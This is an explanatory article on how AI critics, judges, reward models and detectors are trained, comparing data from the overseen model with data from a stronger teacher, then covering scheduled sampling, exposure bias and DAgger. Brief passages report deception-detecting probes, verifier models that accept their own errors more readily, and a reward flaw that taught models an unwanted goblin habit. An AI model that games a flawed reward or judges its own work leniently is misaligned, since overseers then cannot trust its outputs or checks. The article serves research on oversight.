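# Training AI critics, judges and detectors on their own outputs or on a stronger teacher's

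## What an oversight component learns from, and who supplies it

AI companies now use AI models to check the work of other AI models, because coding models produce changes faster than programmers can read them and chat models answer more questions than any staff could grade. A second model, or a small classifier attached to the first, does much of the checking. Here, an *overseer* is any trained component with this job. The *overseen model* is the one whose work it checks, and the *artefact* is what it inspects: an answer, an action, or a patch (a proposed change to a program).

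An overseer learns from examples, which can come from the models that will be deployed, including their mistakes, or from a stronger model. The stronger model's work and judgement are usually better, but it may behave quite differently from the model that needs checking. Researchers often describe this choice as "own outputs versus teacher outputs", a phrase that combines three separate decisions.

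### Four kinds of overseer

A *critic* writes its assessment in words. OpenAI's code reviewer for Codex, its coding system, reads a proposed change, looks through the repository, runs code if it needs to, and comments on the bugs it finds. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

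A *judge* gives a verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models approve or reject 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Every model, at every effort setting, approved at least 45% of those 55.

A *reward model* gives a score, which a developer then uses to train another model. The one that Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built in *SWE-RM* reads the whole record of a coding agent's attempt at a task and predicts a single word, YES or NO. If $l_y$ and $l_n$ are the log probabilities of the two words, the score is

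$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y}+e^{l_n}}.$$

Adding this score to ordinary test results during training raised the agent's success rate on a standard benchmark from 51.8% to 54.8%. Errors in a reward also affect the model trained on it. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traces its models' unusual tendency to mention goblins partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes.

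A *detector* looks for one kind of problem. Google DeepMind uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, to flag requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the probe adds very little computation because Gemini already computes those states.

Different jobs can require different overseers, even when the skill is the same. Trębacz and colleagues want a reward model to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. When programmers read the reviewer's comments, they want the errors it reports to be real, because people switch off a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

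### Policies, teachers and mismatches

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, a *policy* is whatever produces the behaviour. *On-policy* data are samples from the model in question, and *off-policy* data come from any other source. A *teacher* supplies a training signal and a *student* learns from it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* offers a chess comparison: watching a grandmaster shows a novice superb moves, in positions the novice will rarely reach. (On-policy distillation itself, in which a teacher grades text that the student wrote, is the equivalent of a coach marking the novice's own games.)

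When an overseer is trained, "on-policy" data can mean data from the model it oversees or data from the overseer itself, and the literature uses both senses. Shum and colleagues use the term for attempts by the coding model that their reward model will score. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests that separate good patches from bad, and its first training stage counts as off-policy because a fixed stronger model, not the overseer, wrote the example tests. The same training data can therefore be on-policy for the coding model and off-policy for the overseer.

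*Distribution mismatch* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those encountered in use. The difference can be as ordinary as prompt length. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where a few harmful words appear among a lot of harmless text.

A common measure of such failures is the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a reviewer gives two buggy patches suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound patches 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four bad-good pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector's AUROC depends on the dataset. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out cases from their own dataset but 0.468 on other datasets, slightly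 worse than guessing. AUROC also doesn't specify what score should trigger an alarm. The share of bad cases caught at a fixed false alarm rate is closer to what an operator needs to know. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

### Artefacts, text and labels

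The mistakes an overseer sees in training depend on who produced the artefacts. Shum and colleagues isolated this choice rather well, because their reward model writes no critique and its labels always came from running tests, so they could change the coding model that made the attempts and nothing else. For the smaller of two Qwen coders, training the reward model on that coder's own attempts gave an AUROC of 0.785, training on Claude's gave 0.778, and a mixture gave 0.804. For the larger coder, the figures were 0.727, 0.728 and 0.751. Training on own attempts came out ahead when the reward model had to pick the larger coder's best attempt out of 32, but only by two to four tasks in 500, which I would not rely on.

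*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) found a larger effect in an earlier experiment. A verifier trained only on attempts by Claude and GPT models stalled at about 22% of tasks solved when it chose among eight attempts. Training on the overseen model's own attempts gave a moderate gain, and training on a mixture of both reached 27%. The model's own attempts included about twice as many successes, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

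A critic writes its critique one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it, so its training text also determines which partial critiques it practises continuing. A critic trained only to continue a teacher's polished openings may do worse when continuing its own clumsier ones, a weakness known as exposure bias. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, kept the artefacts and the teacher fixed and varied whose writing the verifier learned to continue. The teacher was the verifier's own model with the reference solution in its prompt. Information that the teacher sees and the student does not is called *privileged information*. A verifier that imitated the teacher's finished feedback brought no gain on hard mathematics problems. One that wrote its own feedback, while training pulled its word choices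 towards the teacher's, up to doubled the final success rate. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of who wrote the feedback, because the second verifier was also rewarded for correct verdicts, although that reward alone helped only marginally. Wu and Raghunathan make no general claim from the comparison.

The right verdict then has to come from a *label source*, which can be a person, a test, a stronger model or the overseer itself. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) takes its labels from what programmers did after reading a review comment. Models trained on the comments these labels favoured scored 6 to 9 points higher on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, than models trained on the comments they disfavoured. Another way to get a trustworthy label is to plant the fault. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had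 written and recorded an explanation of each. These labels are almost certainly correct, but the inserted bugs may not resemble the ones ChatGPT makes.

"Own outputs" can mean the overseer's critiques or the overseen model's artefacts, and the two meanings coincide only when one model does both jobs. OpenAI's coder and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Anthropic has fine-tuned open-weight models to answer whether they had lied, using lies drawn from those same models. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) describes an in-between case, in which the coder and critic share a frozen network but each has its own small set of trainable weights.

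Whether a model checks its own work matters because models are more lenient with their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjustment for its general leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more similar a verifier was to the solver, the more wrong answers it accepted. Still, models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) that trained on checking their own solutions also became better at checking another model's.

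### One code reviewer, four training sets

Suppose a company runs a mid-sized coding model and wants to train a separate reviewer for its patches. The coding model tends to fix the function named in a bug report but overlook the other parts of the program that call it. The company can also use a stronger model, which seldom makes this mistake and whose errors involve subtler problems, such as two processes writing to the same file at once.

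| Set | Patches from | Reviews from | Verdicts from | Teaches | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Stronger model | Stronger model | Stronger model | What a good review contains | The forgotten callers |
| (b) | Overseen model | Stronger model | Stronger model | The faults it will meet, with good explanations | Practice in continuing its own reviews; a check on the stronger model |
| (c) | Overseen model | Reviewer | Reviewer | Steadiness in its present way of reviewing | Anything it does not already know |
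| (d) | Overseen model | Reviewer | Tests | Which of its own verdicts hold up | Faults the tests miss; patches it never judges correctly |

A reviewer trained on set (a) reads about file conflicts but hardly ever sees a forgotten caller, because most of the patches are excellent. The reviews are excellent too, which makes (a) look like the best set. Set (b) changes only the patches. Many of them contain a forgotten caller, and a competent reviewer points it out.

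What (b) cannot guarantee is that the smaller reviewer learns to find the fault. The stronger model may have traced the callers before it wrote "this breaks the export function", and the reviewer can pick up the sentence without the search. Thinking Machines notes a general form of this, in which students copy a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. The stronger model's verdicts also enter the data unchecked. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' sample, and a company that used it to label those patches would have filed nearly half of the bad ones as sound. (They were hard cases, chosen because ordinary tests had missed them.)

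In (c) the reviewer reads the right patches and writes in its own words, but it gets no new information, which can leave it little to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Qwen coding model revised its programs using its own critiques, its success rate on contest problems rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%, because it broke nearly as many correct programs as it repaired. When the same model could see test results while writing the critiques, the rate reached 11.76%. If the company's reviewer also tends to overlook callers, training on (c) will reinforce that tendency. Having the coding model check the reviews would not expose the problem, because it overlooks callers too. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that both an overseer and whatever is used to test it make, so comparing them does not reveal it.

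Set (d) brings in outside evidence only through the verdicts. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses this kind of filter, keeping only the worked-out verifications whose verdict matches the known answer. If the company's reviewer always passes patches with forgotten callers, the filter removes all its reviews of those patches, and the data has no examples of the fault the reviewer most needs to learn about.

A matching verdict also doesn't show that the reasons are right, so a review that rejects a broken patch over an imaginary fault passes the filter. Cao and He partly address this by also training their critic to predict the type of failure, such as a timeout or a bad import. Xie, Chen and colleagues set a stricter condition and reward a critique only if the coder's revision then passes the tests.

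Tests can also be wrong. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 test-based labels against written rules, 11 changed. Seven patches had failed only because the test required a detail of the official fix that the bug report never mentioned, one had been run against a broken test, and three had passed but were wrong.

Sets (b) and (c) differ in both who wrote the reviews and where the verdicts came from. If (b) produced the better reviewer, the company could not tell whether the stronger model's explanations or its verdicts were responsible. It could find out by adding a fifth set, containing the stronger model's reviews of the overseen model's patches, kept only where tests agree. Working systems already combine these sources. Cao and He can start their critic on a few thousand test verdicts with critiques from a stronger teacher, then move it to programs newly written by the current coder.

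An overseer trained on data from the models in use learns from the kinds of mistakes it will have to judge and from explanations in its own words, but its verdicts on those mistakes may be poor. A stronger model usually supplies better verdicts and explanations, but often for mistakes the overseen model does not make and in words the overseer would not have produced itself.

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from training on its own outputs, even in ordinary training without an overseer. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned each method separately and found that students trained on recorded teacher outputs did nearly as well as students trained on their own. Training on the students' own outputs took 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours. However, the teachers and students in the main comparison were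 trained from the same starting model, which probably made their outputs similar. With larger teachers, training on recorded outputs still recovered most of the teachers' gains, but performance dropped more on tasks outside the training domains.

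## Scheduled sampling: training on a mix of correct and self-generated tokens

The argument for training a model on its own text predates chat models and was not originally about oversight. In 2015, researchers at Google wanted neural networks to write better captions for photographs, and they suspected that the usual training never prepared a network for its own mistakes. Their method, scheduled sampling, sometimes feeds the model its own tokens during training in place of the correct ones, but still trains it to predict the next token of the reference text. Most of the method's problems come from combining self-generated inputs with these unchanged targets.

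### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Standard training gives a language model a correct text and asks it to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. If $x$ is the input (a photograph, say, or a sentence to translate), $y_t$ the correct token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the correct prefix, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

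Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. The "teacher" is the correct text, whoever wrote it, so fine-tuning a critic on a stronger model's recorded critiques is also teacher forcing. When the model predicts the wrong token at position 3, the loss penalises the error, but the correct token still goes into the prefix before the model predicts position 4.

Exposure bias arises because a model in use has to continue from its own tokens instead of correct text. A bad token becomes part of the prefix and can make it unlike any prefix in training, so the next token is more likely to be bad too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that training on expert text implicitly teaches a model that all the preceding steps are right, so a model that has made an error tends to build on it.

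### The algorithm

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed mixing the two kinds of prefix:

1. For the $i$-th batch of training examples, set a probability $\epsilon_i$.
2. At each position, have the model predict the next token from the prefix so far. Score the prediction against the true token, exactly as in teacher forcing.
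3. Flip a coin. With probability $\epsilon_i$, add the true token to the prefix. Otherwise add a token from the model's own prediction, either a random draw or the likeliest one.
4. Move to the next position. After the batch, update the model, lower $\epsilon$ and continue.

With $\epsilon=1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon=0$ the model reads only its own tokens. Training starts near 1 because an untrained model's tokens are close to random. Bengio and colleagues suggested three ways to lower $\epsilon$:

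- linear: $\epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon_{\min},\,k-ci)$, a straight line down to a chosen floor;
- exponential: $\epsilon_i=k^i$ with $k<1$, fastest at the start;
- inverse sigmoid: $\epsilon_i=k/(k+e^{i/k})$ with $k\ge 1$, which stays high for a while and then drops. With $k=100$ it starts at 0.99 and reaches one half at about batch 460.

The schedule matters a good deal. In their published reply to the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, Bengio and colleagues describe trying steadily more aggressive schedules for captioning. CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, rose from 89.5 to 92.1 and then fell abruptly to 89.6. Training that started with a low $\epsilon$ often failed to converge.

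Scheduled sampling can also slow training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that the method is inherently sequential, because each sampled token depends on the ones before it. This hardly slowed the recurrent networks of 2015, which process text token by token anyway. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can train on every position of a correct text at once, but they lose that advantage with scheduled sampling.

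Bengio and colleagues tried the method on captioning, parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) and speech recognition. BLEU-4 also measures overlap with human captions. The speech figure is the share of short audio slices that the model labels wrongly.

| Training | Captions, BLEU-4 | Parsing, F1 | Speech, error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 86.54 | 46.0% |
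| Scheduled sampling, best schedule | 30.6 | 88.08 | 34.5% |
| Own tokens from the start | 11.2 | Often not valid trees | 35.8% |

An entry using scheduled sampling won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge, but some of the method's gain came from adding noise of any kind. Substituting random words instead of the model's own tokens still raised BLEU-4 to 29.2 and CIDEr to 90.9, about a fifth of the full BLEU-4 improvement and half of the CIDEr improvement.

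The speech results show exposure bias most clearly. The teacher-forced network mislabelled only 15% of slices when given the correct previous label, but 46% when it had to rely on its own labels. Neighbouring slices usually share a label, so the network had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the audio. The network that read only its own labels during training did almost equally well in both conditions because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it "effectively ignores its own predictions" and uses the sound.

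### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that scheduled sampling rewards a model for ignoring the prefix, even where the prefix is needed. Suppose, for example, that the data contain only two strings, AA and BB, in equal numbers. A model trained with teacher forcing learns them perfectly, because the second letter always matches the first.

Now set $\epsilon=0$, so that the model supplies the first token itself. It has learned to open with A or B equally often, and its choice has no connection with the string that training happens to be using. Four cases arise, each a quarter of the time:

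| String in the data | First token the model sampled | Target for the second token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A |
| AA | B | A |
| BB | A | B |
| BB | B | B |

Whether the sampled first token is A or B, the target is A half the time and B half the time, so the best prediction is 50/50. The finished model therefore writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and half of its output never occurs in the data. More data or a larger network would not help, because 50/50 is the optimum of the objective. Statisticians call such a training method *inconsistent*.

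Intermediate values of $\epsilon$ cause the same fault less often. When the prefix is A, the target is also A with probability $\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)/2$, so a fully trained model writes an impossible string with probability $(1-\epsilon)/2$. At $\epsilon=0.5$, this is a quarter of its output.

Huszár's general derivation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[P\|Q]$, which measures how far a model's distribution $Q$ is from the true distribution $P$ and is zero when they match. For strings of two tokens, let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true distributions of the first and second token, each taken alone, and let $P(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of the second token when the first is $a$. With $Q_1$ and $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ as the model's versions, scheduled sampling minimises

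$$\mathrm{KL}[P_1\|Q_1]+\epsilon\sum_a P_1(a)\,\mathrm{KL}[P(\cdot\mid a)\|Q(\cdot\mid a)]+(1-\epsilon)\sum_a Q_1(a)\,\mathrm{KL}[P_2\|Q(\cdot\mid a)].$$

The term weighted by $\epsilon$ is ordinary teacher forcing. In the term weighted by $1-\epsilon$, the target is $P_2$, which does not depend on the first token. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the second term dominates, and the optimal model generates the two tokens independently. Huszár suggested that in longer texts a network would learn which tokens are common at each position and use its memory for little more than counting positions. He guessed that the captioning system had avoided this because training stopped before it converged.

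Neglecting the prefix does less harm in captioning and translation than with AA and BB, because the model can still use the input. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's idea and found that scheduled sampling made translation models rely more on the source sentence and less on the prefix. In ordinary use, it raised a German-English Transformer's score slightly, from 34.08 to 34.65 BLEU. But with the correct prefix supplied at every step, the teacher-forced model's score rose to 35.96 and the scheduled-sampling model's fell to 29.84. A model that ignored its prefix completely would have scored the same both ways, so the scheduled-sampling model still relied on its prefix but had become worse at using a correct one. Korakakis and Vlachos treat this loss as forgetting. Penalizing changes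 to the parameters that matter most for correct prefixes raised the score in ordinary use to 35.19.

### Targets that no longer fit

In real text, a mismatch between prefix and target can teach the model odd continuations. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) gives the example of a model that writes "The dog barks" where the reference has "The cat purrs". Scheduled sampling then trains the model to make "purrs" more likely after "dog". The mistake was "dog", but the loss on the third word can't correct that choice, because choosing a single token breaks the chain of derivatives that training depends on.

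Goyal and colleagues replaced the hard choice of a single word with an average of all the words' vectors, weighted heavily toward the most likely word. A small change in the model's relative scores for "dog" and "cat" then changes the loss at the next position, so training can correct the earlier decision. On a German-English translation test, teacher forcing scored 19.11 BLEU, ordinary scheduled sampling scored up to 19.85, and the differentiable version scored up to 20.60.

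Word order causes a separate problem. If the reference is "We had dinner yesterday" and the model has begun "Yesterday we had", the target for the fourth word is "yesterday". The model's translation was fine, and the training signal pushes it towards "Yesterday we had yesterday". Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, let the model write a whole translation first. They then score each reference word against every position in that translation, weighted by how well the word seems to belong there:

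$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\sum_{j}a_{tj}\,p(y_t\mid\tilde y_{<j},x),$$

where $\tilde y_{<j}$ is the model's own prefix up to position $j$ and the weights $a_{tj}$ add up to 1 for each reference word. "Dinner" can now earn its credit after "Yesterday we had".

Combined with ordinary teacher forcing, this raised Vietnamese-English translation from 23.59 to 24.60 BLEU and needed no schedule. Scheduled sampling reached 23.97, but with a fixed 50% rate it lost at least four points. Goyal and colleagues had found that the differentiable version did better than the ordinary one, but it did not in these tests, so its benefit may depend on the set-up.

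Aligning words still doesn't determine the best next word after an arbitrary prefix. Xu and colleagues consider finding that word intractable for translation. They describe an earlier attempt that joined the model's prefix to each possible ending of the reference and kept the best fit. This worked well only when the prefix was close to the reference.

### How much exposure bias matters

Scheduled sampling's disappointing results leave open how serious the problem of accumulating errors was, which can be tested by giving a trained model correct prefixes and measuring how much it improves. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) did this with an English-Chinese system, which gained 1.70 BLEU on the first half of each sentence and 2.64 on the second, as one would expect if errors accumulate. But the second half was still worse than the first even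 with correct prefixes, and models that generated sentences from right to left did better on the left half, which they wrote last. The paper attributes more of the second half's lower quality to grammar than to accumulated errors.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found even less exposure bias in free text. When real Wikipedia text replaced a model's own prefix, human raters scored what followed about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the prefix. The gap did not widen with longer prefixes, and models recovered even from prefixes with shuffled words.

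Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion with GPT-2. They used it to continue 50-token prompts to as many as 512 tokens and measured its error against a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia data. The error grew nearly with the square of the length. Compared with a model whose errors did not accumulate, GPT-2's error was 39% higher when it sampled its words and 61% higher when it always chose the most likely one. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, does not capture this accumulation because it measures predictions after correct prefixes.

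Length probably explains some of the disagreement, since He and colleagues mostly used prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. The GPT-2 experiment also used a language model as its standard of comparison, and that model may predict poorly after strange text, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. Still, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) finds a similar widening gap in a newer image-and-text model that learned from a teacher.

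Unfamiliar inputs make exposure bias much worse. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained translation systems on medical text. Only 1 to 2% of the systems' medical translations were fluent sentences unrelated to the source, but the share was 33 to 35% on other subjects. Further training on the systems' own translations, each scored as a whole against the reference, cut the share on other subjects to between 26 and 29% and barely changed the medical results. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) similarly argues that exposure bias is a matter of how models generalise to unseen sequences, not a fault of standard training. This is a concern for overseers because the artefacts that most need checking are often unusual.

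Recent language models also make more mistakes when their context contains errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum and edited wrong answers into the chat history. The more errors the history contained, the less often a model added the next number correctly, even when the scoring allowed for the wrong starting total. This also happened in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

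Reasoning doesn't fully protect a model from errors in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed solutions into the prompts of 11 reasoning models, told them to check the drafts, and typically saw accuracy drop by 10 to 20%. With one wrong draft in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on a set of hard competition problems, while GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Confidence is a poor guide to which answers will stay correct. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), a small Gemma model's accuracy on a problem with a clean context had almost no correlation with its accuracy after ten errors in its earlier turns.

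These experiments cover more than exposure bias in the original sense. Reasoning models have usually been trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, including their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest another cause: a model that predicts likely continuations will continue a pattern of errors as readily as any other pattern.

### A critique that has taken a wrong turn

Training a critic on prefixes it wrote itself helps only if the target correctly continues those prefixes. Suppose a patch changes a date function so that it returns nothing for a blank field, and the reference critique reads "The export function still expects a date and will crash on blank rows." If the critic begins with "The test file", scheduled sampling would train it to continue with "still expects a date and will crash on blank rows", producing a convincing but false criticism of the test file. If it begins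 with "This patch looks safe because", the next target would be "a", the sixth word of the reference, which teaches it nothing useful.

In a good continuation, the critic would withdraw the claim about the test file and then check what else calls the date function. The reference critique contains no such continuation, because its author never made the mistake. Someone has to read the critic's attempt and write one. DAgger uses the same idea, asking an expert what to do in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

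Some labels stay correct even after the model makes a mistake. The verdict "reject" remains correct whatever the critic has written so far, because it depends only on the patch. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses a similar property in a system that searches for evidence in several steps. The known set of relevant passages provides a correct target at every step, even after the system has fetched an irrelevant one. A list of bugs planted in a patch could likewise provide targets for a critic, since any bug it has not yet mentioned is still there to find. But the list would not show how to get from a false claim to the next bug.

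Telling a model that a draft is wrong may not be enough either. When Cheng and colleagues did this, most models still produced solutions that resembled the drafts. Fine-tuning models to start afresh after rejecting a draft recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

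## DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), four years before scheduled sampling. In DAgger, the learner is allowed to make mistakes, and an expert then tells it what to do next. Ross and colleagues tested the method mainly on video games.

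### Imitation and compounding error

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as an expert would, using the expert's choices instead of a reward. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trains a model to predict the action the expert took in each recorded situation, or *state*. Fine-tuning a critic on a stronger model's critiques is behaviour cloning, where the state is the patch plus the critique so far and the action is the next token.

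Standard supervised learning assumes that a model's answers don't affect which cases it gets next, but a driving program's answers do. If the program steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows a view that is rare in the expert's recordings. The program's next prediction is worse, and it drifts further. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and exposure bias is the same problem in text generation.

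Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model gives each item in a sequence one of two labels, and each correct label depends on the one before. The model is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous label. In use, it relies on its own previous label, so one mistake makes every later label wrong until a second mistake cancels it. Over 100 items, the expected number of wrong labels is about 29, instead of the one that a 1% error rate would normally produce.

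### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Have the expert do the task, record its states and actions, and train a first learner on them.
2. In round $i$, run the task with a mixture of the two. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the current learner does.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in every state the run visited, including those where the learner acted.
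4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the whole collection and return to step 2. At the end, keep the learner that does best on validation runs.

The mixture is $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi_i$ is the current learner. Setting $\beta_i$ to zero after the first round often works best, but lowering it gradually can prevent a poor early learner from filling the data with states that later learners will never visit.

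DAgger's labels fit the states the learner actually reached, because the expert chooses them for those states. Scheduled sampling takes its targets from the original training sentence, so they may not fit what the learner wrote. For example, it could give "purrs" as the target after "The dog", which an expert would not choose.

Keeping the old data matters because each new learner visits somewhat different states, and training on only the latest ones could bring back earlier mistakes. Always choosing the policy that does best on all the data so far is a known strategy in online learning, where a learner must commit to a choice before seeing the next batch of data. Under suitable conditions, this strategy has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. DAgger's guarantee depends on this property.

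### The two bounds

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. For behaviour cloning, let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert in a state from the expert's own runs. (This is an error rate, not the mixing probability of scheduled sampling.) Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

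The learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is up to about $T\epsilon$. After that, it may be in states its training didn't cover and incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to $T$ remaining steps. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of up to about $T^2\epsilon$, and for some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast.

For DAgger, the bound is

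$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, which has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy in hindsight, measured on the states from all $N$ rounds. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$.

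The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert finishes. Letting the learner take one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then adds at most $u$, because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Repeating this $T$ times turns a run entirely by the expert into one entirely by the learner. The proof needs an error rate measured in states the learner reaches, so DAgger collects those states.

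Suppose a task has 100 steps, the error rate is 1%, and a mistake adds at most 2 to the total loss if the expert then repairs it. The cloning bound is $100^2\times0.01=100$, which is as bad as failing at every step, so it guarantees nothing. The DAgger bound is $2\times100\times0.01=2$, plus the remainder.

This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its error rate covers a messier set of states and will often be higher. With a 5% error rate, its bound would be 10. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which suits the simple linear models that Ross and colleagues trained but not neural networks.

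### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, a human steered around a track floating in space, and a linear model learned to steer from the screen image. The cloned model kept falling off, and more laps by the human did not help because the laps were so similar. Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. SMILe, an earlier method that blends all the policies it has trained, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

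For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player never learned what to do when it was right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's training data included those situations. The best version of DAgger, which halved the expert's share of control each round, travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. A version that gave the learner full control after the first round averaged 2,980.

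The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess does limited harm here because it doesn't change the image of the next letter.

DAgger also works with language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained coding agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a larger teacher taking some of the turns and labelling all of them. The smaller agent solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the larger solved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the best alternative, in which the teacher graded the student's own tokens. On 100 held-out tasks from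 the training collection, the lead was only one task for the smaller agent and three for the larger.

### What the expert has to be able to do

DAgger needs an expert to say what they would do in a great many situations, and people find this awkward. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), participants watched a robot's poor attempts and afterwards had difficulty supplying the control they would have given at each moment. *HG-DAgger* (2018) offers the explanation that people steer by watching the effects of their actions, but the robot never carries out the actions they supply as DAgger labels. If the human and the robot take turns steering instead, the controls can seem to lag.

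A stronger model can answer any number of questions, but it may answer poorly in a state it would never have reached itself. As the last section described, many reasoning models solve fewer problems when the prompt contains a wrong draft, although the performance of the strongest models barely drops.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the expert's help. A student coding agent works on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30, then a stronger model takes over and finishes. In one run the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the expert found and fixed it. Each completed run produces a patch, so tests can show whether the expert's help worked, which isn't possible with a single DAgger label. The student trains only on the expert's part of successful runs. The resulting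 agents solved 13 to 14% more tasks, in relative terms, than agents trained on complete expert runs. The method loses DAgger's guarantee, because the states after the handover come from the expert's actions again.

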